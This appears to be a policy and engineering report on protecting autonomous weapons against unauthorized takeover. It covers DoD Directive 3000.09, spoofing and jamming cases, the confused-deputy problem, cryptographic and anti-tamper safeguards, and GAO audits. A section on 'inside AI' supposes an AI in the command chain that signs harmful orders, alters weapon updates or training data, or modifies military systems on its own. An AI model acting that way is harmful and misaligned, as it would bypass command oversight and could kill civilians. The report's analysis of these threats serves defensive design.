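# Protecting autonomous weapons against takeover by unauthorized parties, including AI

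## What it means to commandeer a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon system autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. Governments have not agreed on a common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The American definition excludes semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles, which engage only targets that an operator has picked. Some autonomy of this kind is already routine. By 2015, at least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems that can shoot down missiles and aircraft on their own while a person supervises, according to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015).

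Any weapon can end up in the wrong hands, but an autonomous one leaves the hijacker less to do. A cyberattack might ground a modern fighter, but it is unlikely to let an attacker fly the aircraft away with the pilot still in the cockpit. A remotely piloted drone is easier to hijack, though the hijacker has to reproduce the pilot's controls. Defense One pointed out that the hijacker of an autonomous weapon need only change its high-level instructions, and the weapon carries out the rest. Safeguards against this include protection against tampering, coded commands, limits on place and time, fuzes that arm only after detecting physical signs of launch, and designs that require a human act before the weapon can fire. Judging any of these safeguards requires knowing what it is meant to prevent.

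### Commandeering and its neighbours

Commandeering a weapon means gaining control of it without its owner's authorization. The new controller must be able to choose what the weapon does; stopping the owner from choosing is not enough. An army that takes over an enemy's drone has commandeered it, even if the takeover is lawful.

American law already distinguishes commandeering a drone from most other ways of interfering with it. A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets the military act against drones that threaten its facilities. It lists seizing or exercising control, which is commandeering, separately from actions that are not: intercepting the control signals, disrupting control, confiscating the aircraft, and disabling or destroying it.

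Jamming denies control of a drone by transmitting radio noise, so that the drone cannot receive signals from its operator or the navigation satellites. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares this to drowning out a song with something louder, or with another rapper at the same speed. How the drone reacts depends on how its makers programmed it. *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that jamming over Kyiv in December 2026 forced Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems. The defenders had taken control from the Russians but had not gained it themselves, because electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect such drones, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser who described the attack (Stanovych,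 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

Some writers use the term "takeover" more broadly. An article in Technology and Society counts jamming among the "hostile takeover" threats to drones, alongside malware and hacked radio links. This grouping is useful for listing threats but a poor guide to choosing safeguards, because a check that stops forged orders does not stop jamming.

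Interception is reading the data that passes between a weapon and its operator. It can expose a mission and help someone prepare a later attack (*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, 2025), but it does not give them control of the weapon. Physical capture is taking possession of the weapon. It may or may not lead to control, just as someone who has a locked phone may or may not be able to read what is on it.

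Spoofing means feeding a system false inputs. The usual target is satellite navigation, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS). A receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. Those signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Military GPS signals are encrypted. Civil signals are open to everyone and unauthenticated, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explained, so a civil receiver has no built-in way to tell a good forgery from a real signal. Many commercial drones have little besides civil GPS to navigate by, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Spoofing a drone does not always mean commandeering it, since the false signals may only make it crash.

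A malfunction differs from commandeering because it doesn't put anyone new in control. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator accepted the classification. Nine days later another Patriot reacted to a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and hit a US Navy fighter. Both accounts come from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Department of Defense groups malfunctions, jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks under "failure", which suits a policy meant to prevent unintended engagements whatever their cause. But the cause matters when protecting against commandeering,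 because an adversary who finds a weakness will use it again.

The definition also excludes misuse by the rightful owner. A government that orders an unlawful strike with its own weapon still has authority over that weapon. But an officer who uses valid codes for an attack that superiors have forbidden has access without authority, so the definition counts this as commandeering.

### Hard cases

The first example is a drone tricked into landing by false navigation signals. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone this way in 2011. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called that claim highly questionable but showed that something similar is possible. In June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the three University of Texas researchers transmitted false civil GPS signals to their own hovering drone from about 620 metres away. The drone's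 autopilot corrected for movements that had not happened, and the researchers forced the aircraft down. They reported short-term control in all three dimensions. They also reported that it is not difficult to crash a drone this way, but that fine control is difficult because the attacker has to know the drone's true position from moment to moment and anticipate how its autopilot will respond.

Their university's announcement, WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), used the word "commandeered", which seems right for the aircraft. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) gives a narrower definition, in which a drone is captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's own estimates of its position and speed. That definition covers control over what the navigation system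 computes, but not control over the warhead. So a lured drone is a commandeered aircraft for as long as the spoofer can choose where it goes, but it is a commandeered weapon only if the spoofer can also choose what it strikes. If a munition attacks map coordinates, controlling where it goes may be enough to control what it strikes, because a false position moves the strike. A munition that has to recognise its target by camera might arrive at the wrong place and find nothing to attack.

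Events around the Baltic in 2026 are close to the line between denying control of a weapon and commandeering it. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania accuses Russia of using false satellite signals to push Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace, and that one drone hit a Latvian oil depot on May 7 and exploded. A Lithuanian official counted 36 spoofing antennae in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, up from three in early 2025, with a reach of up to 450 km, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Moscow has often denied such accusations. Even if Lithuania is right, sending a drone off course without choosing where it comes down is still denial of control. Russia commandeered the drone that hit the depot only if someone in Kaliningrad chose that target and could expect the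 drone to reach it.

Two tactics used by Secret's unit in Ukraine are somewhat hard to classify. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal and resume their course when it returns. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. CNAS calls exploiting predictable reactions like this "behavioral hacking". The unit decides where the drone spends its last minutes but cannot make it do anything useful, so this is closer to denial. For a time the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect. The drones accepted it as coming from their operator, then lost contact and fell. Although they carried out a forged order, the only result was a crash, so this was sabotage. It should still worry a designer far more than jamming, because a link that accepts one forged order may accept a more harmful one.

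An enemy that recovers a drone intact, takes it apart and builds copies, but never flies the original, has taken a design without commandeering a weapon. This can still lead to commandeering later if the captured drone holds keys or reveals software flaws that the rest of the fleet shares, so the safeguards should include protection against tampering.

The last case matters most for what follows. In it, an attacker compromises the planner, the person or program that turns a commander's intentions into mission orders. The planner then orders an attack on the wrong target, and the weapon obeys because the order carries all the correct codes.

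Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to put some output in a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. Nobody broke in or forged anything. The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and no way to keep the two apart.

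The compromised planner is a deputy of the same kind. Although nobody touched the weapon, it was commandeered, because the new controller gained working control without authority. The order was *authentic*, because it really came from the planner, but it was not *authorized*, because nobody entitled to order the attack had decided on it. Human soldiers sometimes notice the difference. CNAS observed that they might dismiss an order to attack their own side as an enemy trick, while an autonomous system lacks the flexibility to disregard an order that makes no sense.

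### Four things a controller needs

The worked examples use an invented loitering munition, a drone that carries a built-in warhead, circles over an area and then dives into a target. It costs $20,000 and cruises at 100 km/h for 40 minutes, so it can cover about 67 km. It has a radio link, a mission computer that navigates and selects targets, and a separate fuze that sets off the warhead. All its figures are illustrative.

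Anyone who wants to use this munition, authorized or not, needs the physical weapon in working order, a communication link to it, software that will carry out the mission, and either the authority to give orders or something the weapon accepts as authority.

| What the controller needs | In the example munition | What guards it |
|---|---|---|
| The physical weapon | Airframe, motor, warhead, fuze | Anti-tamper protection; the safe-and-arm device in the fuze |
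| The communication link | Radio | Command authentication, backed by encryption |
| The software | Programs and firmware in the mission computer | Signed firmware; anti-tamper protection |
| The authority to give orders | Keys, and the people and systems entitled to use them | Key management; hardware-level human authorization |

The known attacks on civilian drones fall into nearly the same categories. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) covers attacks on communications, malware in software and firmware, hardware weaknesses, and tricking operators to get their passwords.

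A hijacker can acquire the four in different ways. Someone who forges an order over the radio never touches the airframe and relies on the owner having launched a working munition. If only ten minutes of flight remain, the hijacker can reach only targets within about 17 km. A soldier who finds the munition in a field has the airframe and warhead but not the keys. The soldier's side could replace the mission computer and radio with its own, in effect building a new drone around salvaged parts. No check on radio orders would prevent that, because the part that did the checking would be gone. The separate fuze might still keep the warhead from detonating.

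Geofences, the software limits on where a vehicle may fly or fire, restrict what the munition can do no matter who controls it, including the owner. They are not in the table because they don't protect any of the four.

### Keys, signatures and firmware

Most safeguards for the link and the software depend on cryptography, and two of its functions are easy to confuse. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. A link can have either without the other, and authentication matters more for preventing commandeering. If the example munition encrypts its video but does not authenticate its orders, an enemy cannot watch the video but may still be able to send the munition to a new target. If it authenticates its orders but does not encrypt them, the enemy can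 read the orders but cannot forge them.

A key is a very large number that works like a password for these operations. In a secret-key system, the sender and the weapon hold the same key. This is fast and simple, but each weapon carries a key that can create valid orders as well as check them, so capturing one weapon may endanger every other weapon that shares its key. Public-key systems use a private key, which the owner guards, and a public key, which anyone may have.

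A digital signature is the public-key form of authentication, in which a private key produces the signature and a public key can only check it. Capturing a munition that holds only the public key therefore does not enable the captor to sign orders. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, lists authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot credibly deny having signed) as properties that signatures provide, and excludes confidentiality. The protection depends on how well the private key is handled, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* also stresses. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not that a person understood the order or wanted it.

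Firmware is the software stored in a device's chips that starts the device and runs its hardware. It can include the program that checks signatures, and an attacker who can replace that program can remove the check. Manufacturers therefore sign firmware too, and build the chip to refuse any version whose signature does not match.

### Outside attackers and inside AI

A weapon's command chain is the people and systems an order passes through before the weapon acts on it. An outside attacker is a human or AI with no valid access to the weapon or its command systems. An inside AI is one the military has given a role in planning, software, targeting or command.

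A safeguard can hinder an outside attacker but not an inside AI, or the reverse. For the example munition, a signature check forces an outside attacker to steal a key, break the cryptography or find a flaw in the program that does the checking. An inside AI that drafts the mission orders needs none of this, because the command chain routinely signs its drafts. A rule that two officers must review every change to a mission plan constrains an inside AI but not an enemy engineer with physical access to the munition. A geofence might stop either one, depending on who can load a new map.

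Outside and inside attackers can be hard to tell apart in practice. A thief with a stolen password is an outside attacker, since nobody granted the thief access, but the weapon cannot distinguish the thief from the operator. An outside attacker may also work through an inside AI by feeding it false reports or hidden instructions. The AI is then Hardy's confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and may have no harmful aim of its own.

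## What United States policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, has dealt with commandeering since it was first issued in November 2012. The version that replaced it in January 2023 describes commandeering in different words. The directive is an internal Department of Defense order, not a law, so the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without Congress's approval, as an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal pointed out.

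### From "loss of control" to "interfering"

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required designers to protect a weapon's hardware and software in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The quoted phrase is close to a definition of commandeering. In 2023 the department replaced it with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

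The new phrase is broader. Interference includes taking control of a weapon, but also jamming it or making it crash with a forged order, as Secret's unit did in Ukraine. A designer who read the 2012 clause literally could have ignored forged orders of that kind, because they don't give anyone control of the weapon.

A less conspicuous change does narrow the duty. In 2012, testing had to ensure that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to loss of control. The 2023 clause mentions only minimizing failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose an enemy takes control of the example munition and lands it intact behind enemy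 lines. The enemy may now have the munition's keys. The 2012 clause covered this loss of control, but the 2023 clause does not clearly cover it, since the munition has attacked nothing.

The duty overall has probably not shrunk much. Interference by unauthorized parties still determines how much protection a design needs, and the 2023 text added a duty to monitor weapons for changes that call for retesting, so that the weapons continue to resist such interference. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office, said the aim of the revision was to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers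 the directive inadequate, agreed that the revision was not radical.

One rule did disappear. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapons would not start choosing their own targets when they lost contact with their operators. Without such a rule, an enemy can make a supervised weapon operate unsupervised by jamming it, much as jamming over Kyiv did to Russian drones. The practical loss may be small, since a weapon designed to switch over in this way needed senior approval before 2023 and still does.

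### What the 2023 text requires

Semi-autonomous weapons, like autonomous ones, must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. The protection must be "appropriate" to the consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference, so a $20,000 munition with a small warhead needs less protection than an armed jet. But munitions may share cryptographic keys, and the directive does not specify whether designers should weigh the consequences for each weapon or for the whole fleet. It also sets no minimum level of protection, and refers designers to a general cybersecurity instruction and a military standard on system safety.

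A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Suppose a commander sends the example munition to attack vehicles in a square five kilometres across within the next 20 minutes. If it finds none in that time, it must not use its remaining 20 minutes of flight to search the next valley without further input from the operator. These limits would also restrict a hijacker who could not replace them or deceive the munition about its position. Designers have to work out for themselves how to prevent hijackers from doing either.

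Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development, the officials verify that the design's anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity address the risk of failure, and that the test plans allow for adversary action. Before fielding, they verify that the developers have built in these protections. A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Before the policy's 2023 update, some Defense Department leaders had treated the review as a de facto barrier to developing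 autonomous systems, according to Lawfare.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the reviews, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming weapons and other equipment. The example munition attacks targets it selects itself, so it would need both reviews. If its makers removed that ability and an operator picked every target, it would count as semi-autonomous and need neither review, but it would still need anti-tamper protection.

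After a weapon's initial operational testing, any changes to it must be tested to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides what this testing involves. Testers look in particular for new operating states. For example, if a software update makes a munition circle instead of landing when it loses contact, circling is a new state, and they must test how the munition behaves while circling. Testers must also identify "other relevant changes". Retraining the munition's target-recognition software, for instance, could change what it attacks without creating a new state. Whether testers catch such a change depends on how thoroughly they test.

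### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who share the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. Under a waiver, the weapon must still be protected and tested, but senior officials no longer have to verify this at the two reviews. The 2012 version did not allow officials to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

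The Pentagon can still grant waivers under Directive 3000.09, but it must now report them to Congress. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The rule also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. Because the notice comes after the waiver, a weapon could be in use before the committees hear of it.

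Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found another gap. The Pentagon does not have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver past its original period, and an open-ended waiver might last for years without scrutiny. An earlier act requires annual reports that list waivers, but each report covers only its own period, so a waiver from a previous year might not appear.

### Rapid reprogramming

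The 2023 text added a requirement that is in tension with retesting. Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must demonstrate that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms "on new input data".

If the example munition turns out to mistake ambulances for army trucks, its owner needs to correct every munition in stock within days. But a system that can deliver a correction to a thousand munitions overnight can deliver a harmful change just as fast. Signing updates does not protect against someone who alters an update before the owner signs it, or who tampers with the algorithms' training data. An inside AI that writes updates or prepares training data could do either.

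Retesting is the directive's main check on such changes, but urgent updates leave less time for testing. The directive does not specify whether speed or testing takes priority. A designer could limit the damage from a bad update by putting some safeguards, such as the fuze, where no software update can change them, but the directive does not require this.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive defines failure broadly enough to include enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, such as when a supplier delivers a part with a tampered chip. Both were already on the 2012 list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out. A weapon's designers therefore have to account for sabotage at a supplier's factory.

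The compromised planner is harder to fit under the directive's definition of failure, which requires that a system lose its intended function or be unable to perform as intended or designed. A munition that carries out a correctly coded order has arguably done what its designers intended. The strike would still be an unintended engagement, because no commander chose the target. But the fault lies in the planning software, and the directive applies only to weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not have covered a surveillance drone like the RQ-170 that Iran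 claimed to have captured.

The directive does not prescribe any particular device for the weapons it covers. Designers could meet its limits on time and area with software alone, without geofence hardware. The directive also does not require cryptographic arming, which keeps the firing circuit disabled until it receives a valid coded authorization, or any device that prevents the weapon from firing without a human act.

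The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that this does not require a human in the loop, because a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. A Defense Department official nevertheless told reporters that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention once activated. It therefore does not require a person's approval before a weapon controlled by a hijacked computer fires.

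### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to complete it and required a review every year after that. One stated purpose is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. The memorandum gives no instructions on the directive's clauses about tampering and interference.

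A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite while the Pentagon was under pressure to field weapons faster. Gallego (2026) argued that a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace, so adversaries have a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating poorly tested weapons. By this argument, a single strike on a village could serve a hijacker's purpose even if it destroyed nothing of military value. Gallego asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation and whether it had assessed adversaries' intentions, and he requested answers by June 26.

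The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished update could exist. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the committees need not publish the notice. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up the command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, and aims to have it in initial operation by October 1, 2027.

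NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum followed a dispute in February and March with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

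The rule could help prevent commandeering, because an attacker who breaks into a supplier may gain whatever remote access the supplier has to the military's systems. But a supplier that discovers that someone has corrupted its model could not shut the model down remotely unless the government agreed. Contract clauses bind only companies, so against adversaries the rule depends on the "other means", for which the memorandum contains little beyond general requirements for security and testing. The rule also might not cover an inside AI that altered other military systems on its own, because the AI would be neither a company nor, in the usual sense, an adversary.

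Congress may write some of the policy into law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft of the 2027 defense act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. They describe the Senate draft as considerably more detailed, with firmer minimum standards, but say it does not directly address waivers.

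## Anti-tamper protection of hardware and software

Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons, but a separate policy governs the Pentagon's anti-tamper work. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), or Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as systems engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information in American weapons, including exported ones. Its purpose is to make it harder for an adversary to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system through reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works.

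### What the policy protects

Despite its name, critical program information mostly refers to pieces of technology. A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines it as elements of American capability that contribute to the "warfighters' technical advantage" and whose compromise would undermine the country's military preeminence. These include software algorithms and specific hardware, in the weapon itself or in its training and maintenance equipment. The level of protection depends partly on exposure, which is how likely an adversary is to get hold of the weapon. It also depends on how much advantage the United States would lose and what it would take to regain it.

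The Pentagon first told the armed services to use anti-tamper techniques in February 1999, out of fear that its weapons technology would be copied. Huber and Scott (1999) explained the reasons for this fear that autumn in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*. The United States was selling more of its advanced weapons to allies, partly to bring down unit prices, and its forces were deploying abroad far more often than during the Cold War, so they would lose more equipment in battle and by accident. There was also a precedent from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union obtained the technology of the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile and quickly produced a clone, which NATO called the Atoll.

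Huber and Scott open with an imagined war in which an uncrewed combat aircraft crashes in enemy territory with an advanced missile undamaged beside it. The officers in the story worry that the enemy will read the missile's algorithms and update its own jammers, not that it will fire the missile. Similar fears persist. An adviser to the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in November that Iranian experts were reverse-engineering American equipment captured in this year's war, according to *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran has reason to make such claims whether or not they are true.

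A policy designed to preserve a technical lead does not fit commandeering very well, because a weapon can be worth hijacking even if it contains nothing advanced. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023), a presentation by the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper, lists waypoints and target locations, cryptographic solutions, and unmodified commercial technology among the things that do not count as critical program information. A hijacker of the example munition would want several of these. Other rules cover cryptography, and Directive 5200.47E has the National Security Agency confirm that a weapon's cryptographic protection matches its level of anti-tamper protection. But a munition made entirely of commercial electronics and ordinary software might contain no critical program information. Directive 5200.47E would then give its makers no reason to add anti-tamper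 protection, although Directive 3000.09 would still require some.

### How the layers work

The Pentagon usually classifies the anti-tamper techniques used on a particular weapon, because knowing them helps an adversary defeat them. The general types are public, and many also protect phones and payment terminals. Some keep secrets from being read, and others keep the weapon's software from being changed.

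The munition's software and data stay encrypted in storage, and the processor decrypts them as it needs them. Someone who removes the memory chips and copies them therefore cannot read the contents. But the munition has to contain the decryption key, because otherwise it could not start up on its own. Designers still have to hide that key, though it is much smaller than the software it protects.

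A separate security chip is a good place to keep a weapon's cryptographic keys. The chip also performs the calculations that use the keys, so they never leave it. The mission computer sends the chip a message and gets back a result. An attacker who takes over the mission computer still cannot copy the keys, but may be able to make the chip use them for as long as the takeover lasts.

The next layers protect the chips against physical tampering. Opaque coatings make it difficult to extract or dissect a chip without badly damaging it. A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds the electronics with fine wiring, so that cutting or drilling into it breaks a circuit. Other sensors can detect light inside a sealed box, or abnormal temperatures and voltages. The enclosure or any of these sensors can trigger zeroization, the deliberate erasure of the keys. Keys are small enough to erase almost instantly,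 and without them nobody, including the owner, can use the encrypted software.

Zeroization works only if a sensor detects the intrusion and the circuit still has power. A munition that has lain in a field for a month may have a flat battery. Designers can store the keys in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, but then soldiers have to load keys into every munition that comes out of long storage. False alarms are another problem, since a hard landing or a careless mechanic could disable a working weapon. Huber and Scott gave the extreme example of self-destructing components, which a depot may have trouble repairing if opening the lid sets off an explosive.

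Secure boot protects a munition's software against alteration. The manufacturer permanently builds a small program into a chip, together with a means of checking the owner's signatures. When the munition powers up, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the mission software. An enemy who changed one line of the target-recognition code would also have to alter the operating system, the software that checks the operating system, and finally the permanent program in the chip.

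A weapon needs both secure boot and encrypted memory because, as with radio orders, signing software does not hide it and encrypting it does not reliably reveal changes. Tamper-detecting enclosures help keep the software secret and unaltered, since an intruder has to get inside them to read or replace the chips.

The checks also happen only at start-up. Genuine software with a flaw still has a valid signature, and an attacker may be able to exploit the flaw once the software is running. Old versions with known weaknesses keep valid signatures too, so designers often add a counter that stops anyone from reinstalling them.

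### What the auditors found

The best public evidence on how anti-tamper protection works in practice comes from two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Both describe how the policy worked in its first decade, and the Pentagon has since rewritten much of it.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) covers 17 weapons programmes, which it does not name. The auditors collected data and interviewed officials from these programmes in 2003. Twelve reported having critical technologies, and the auditors examined six in depth. Most of the programmes they visited had experienced or expected higher costs, and some had fallen behind schedule.

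| Programme | Cost of anti-tamper protection | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that included a receiver unit | Estimated $31 million increase in total unit cost (10%) | None reported |
| Programme seeking a larger budget | Estimated $56 million (10%) | Work waiting for separate funding |
| Programme that had modified its contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit in later production | Contributed to a six-month delay |
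| System with two critical technologies, protected only if approved for export | Estimated $87 million, half of the budget for testing | Possibly five years to apply |
| International programme | No estimate yet | 60-day delay so far, waiting for the estimate |

These figures are examples, not averages, because the Pentagon had not systematically collected costs across its programmes. Costs also depend heavily on how much protection a programme chooses. In the third case, the contractor first estimated $35 million, and the programme office reduced the cost by rejecting some of the proposed techniques. The $3,372 per unit would be trivial for a fighter aircraft but is about a sixth of the price of the example munition.

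Some of the problems were technical. One programme applied a generic protective coating that made its system malfunction. A national laboratory then proposed a solution that melted key components, so the contractor had to develop a new coating. Another programme needed a technique for miniaturized parts that was four years late. In the meantime, American personnel guarded the system when it was used abroad, including by locking it in a protected room.

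The more basic problem was deciding what to protect. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In another case, two services used the same critical technology but only one protected it, so an adversary could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one. The manager of a third programme decided against protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy also covered unclassified technology. That programme had lost an estimated 30 systems in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported that adversaries were trying to reverse-engineer the technology.

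Four years later GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found many of the same problems. The auditors interviewed officials from 14 programme offices. Seven were considering or using anti-tamper protection and answered structured questions, while the other seven gave their views of the policy. Four of the five programmes with experience of choosing protective measures had difficulty judging how much protection was enough. One office had received contradictory intelligence assessments of the threat and had to decide for itself which to believe. Another thought that meeting the National Security Agency's requirements for protecting information would be enough, but GAO warned that meeting them does not guarantee anti-tamper protection, although the two overlap. The auditors gave no new dollar figures and did not evaluate whether any programme's protection was adequate.

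GAO recorded that the Pentagon later implemented three of the five recommendations from 2004, mainly through a 2008 instruction on identifying and protecting critical program information. The Pentagon funded a single study instead of setting up continuing checks on whether the tools and techniques were effective. GAO closed both 2008 recommendations as implemented, though one depended on a manual the Pentagon was still writing.

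Measurement of anti-tamper protection remained weak. A GAO summary archived in 2020 still listed anti-tamper among the programmes that should establish metrics for their effectiveness and timeliness. When GAO recommended metrics for the Pentagon's broader effort to protect critical technologies, the department only partially agreed, according to HSToday, a trade publication. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes reforms to the reviews that precede arms exports. The committee that reviews exports of stealth technology now also reviews anti-tamper systems. The report contains no findings on the cost or effectiveness of anti-tamper protection.

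Woods described a final step in which experts review each protected design and report the remaining risk to the programme. Those reports may contain better evidence, but they do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the protection on any American weapon would hold.

### A captured munition

Suppose the example munition fails to detonate and enemy soldiers recover it intact. They send it to a laboratory with skilled engineers, good equipment and months to study it. The engineers want the munition's keys, its target-recognition software, and any flaws that would help them attack other munitions of the same type.

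Each layer of protection slows the engineers. When they copy the memory, they find it encrypted and need the key, which is in a coated chip inside an enclosure that may erase everything if they make a mistake. But the munition cannot send an alert, and its designers cannot respond to a technique they did not anticipate, so the engineers can stop, think and order new equipment.

An enemy laboratory with more than one munition can also practise. Suppose each attempt to extract the key has a 5% chance of success. A laboratory with one munition will probably fail, but with 50 it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. The odds would probably improve with experience. An army that fires cheap munitions by the thousand should expect the enemy to recover many of them.

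GAO wrote in 2004 that anti-tamper (AT) techniques are intended to delay or discourage exploitation and will not prevent it. Huber and Scott recommended overlapping layers of protection because "No AT technique is fool-proof." In 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had extracted secrets from a commercial security chip after months of work, although its manufacturer had designed it to resist physical attack. AI that speeds up reverse engineering would shorten the delay these techniques provide.

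A delay is still valuable if the secret expires before the laboratory extracts it. Suppose extracting a key takes six months. If the owner replaces the keys in all its munitions every month, the laboratory gets a key that has been useless for months. If the whole fleet keeps the same keys for two years, an enemy that captures a munition at the start of that period has working keys for the remaining 18 months. The same enclosure could therefore be adequate or nearly worthless, depending on how often the owner replaces the keys.

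Software flaws last longer than keys. If the laboratory finds that a malformed message crashes the munition's radio, changing the keys might not fix the flaw. The owner has to find and correct it, and may not know that the enemy has found it.

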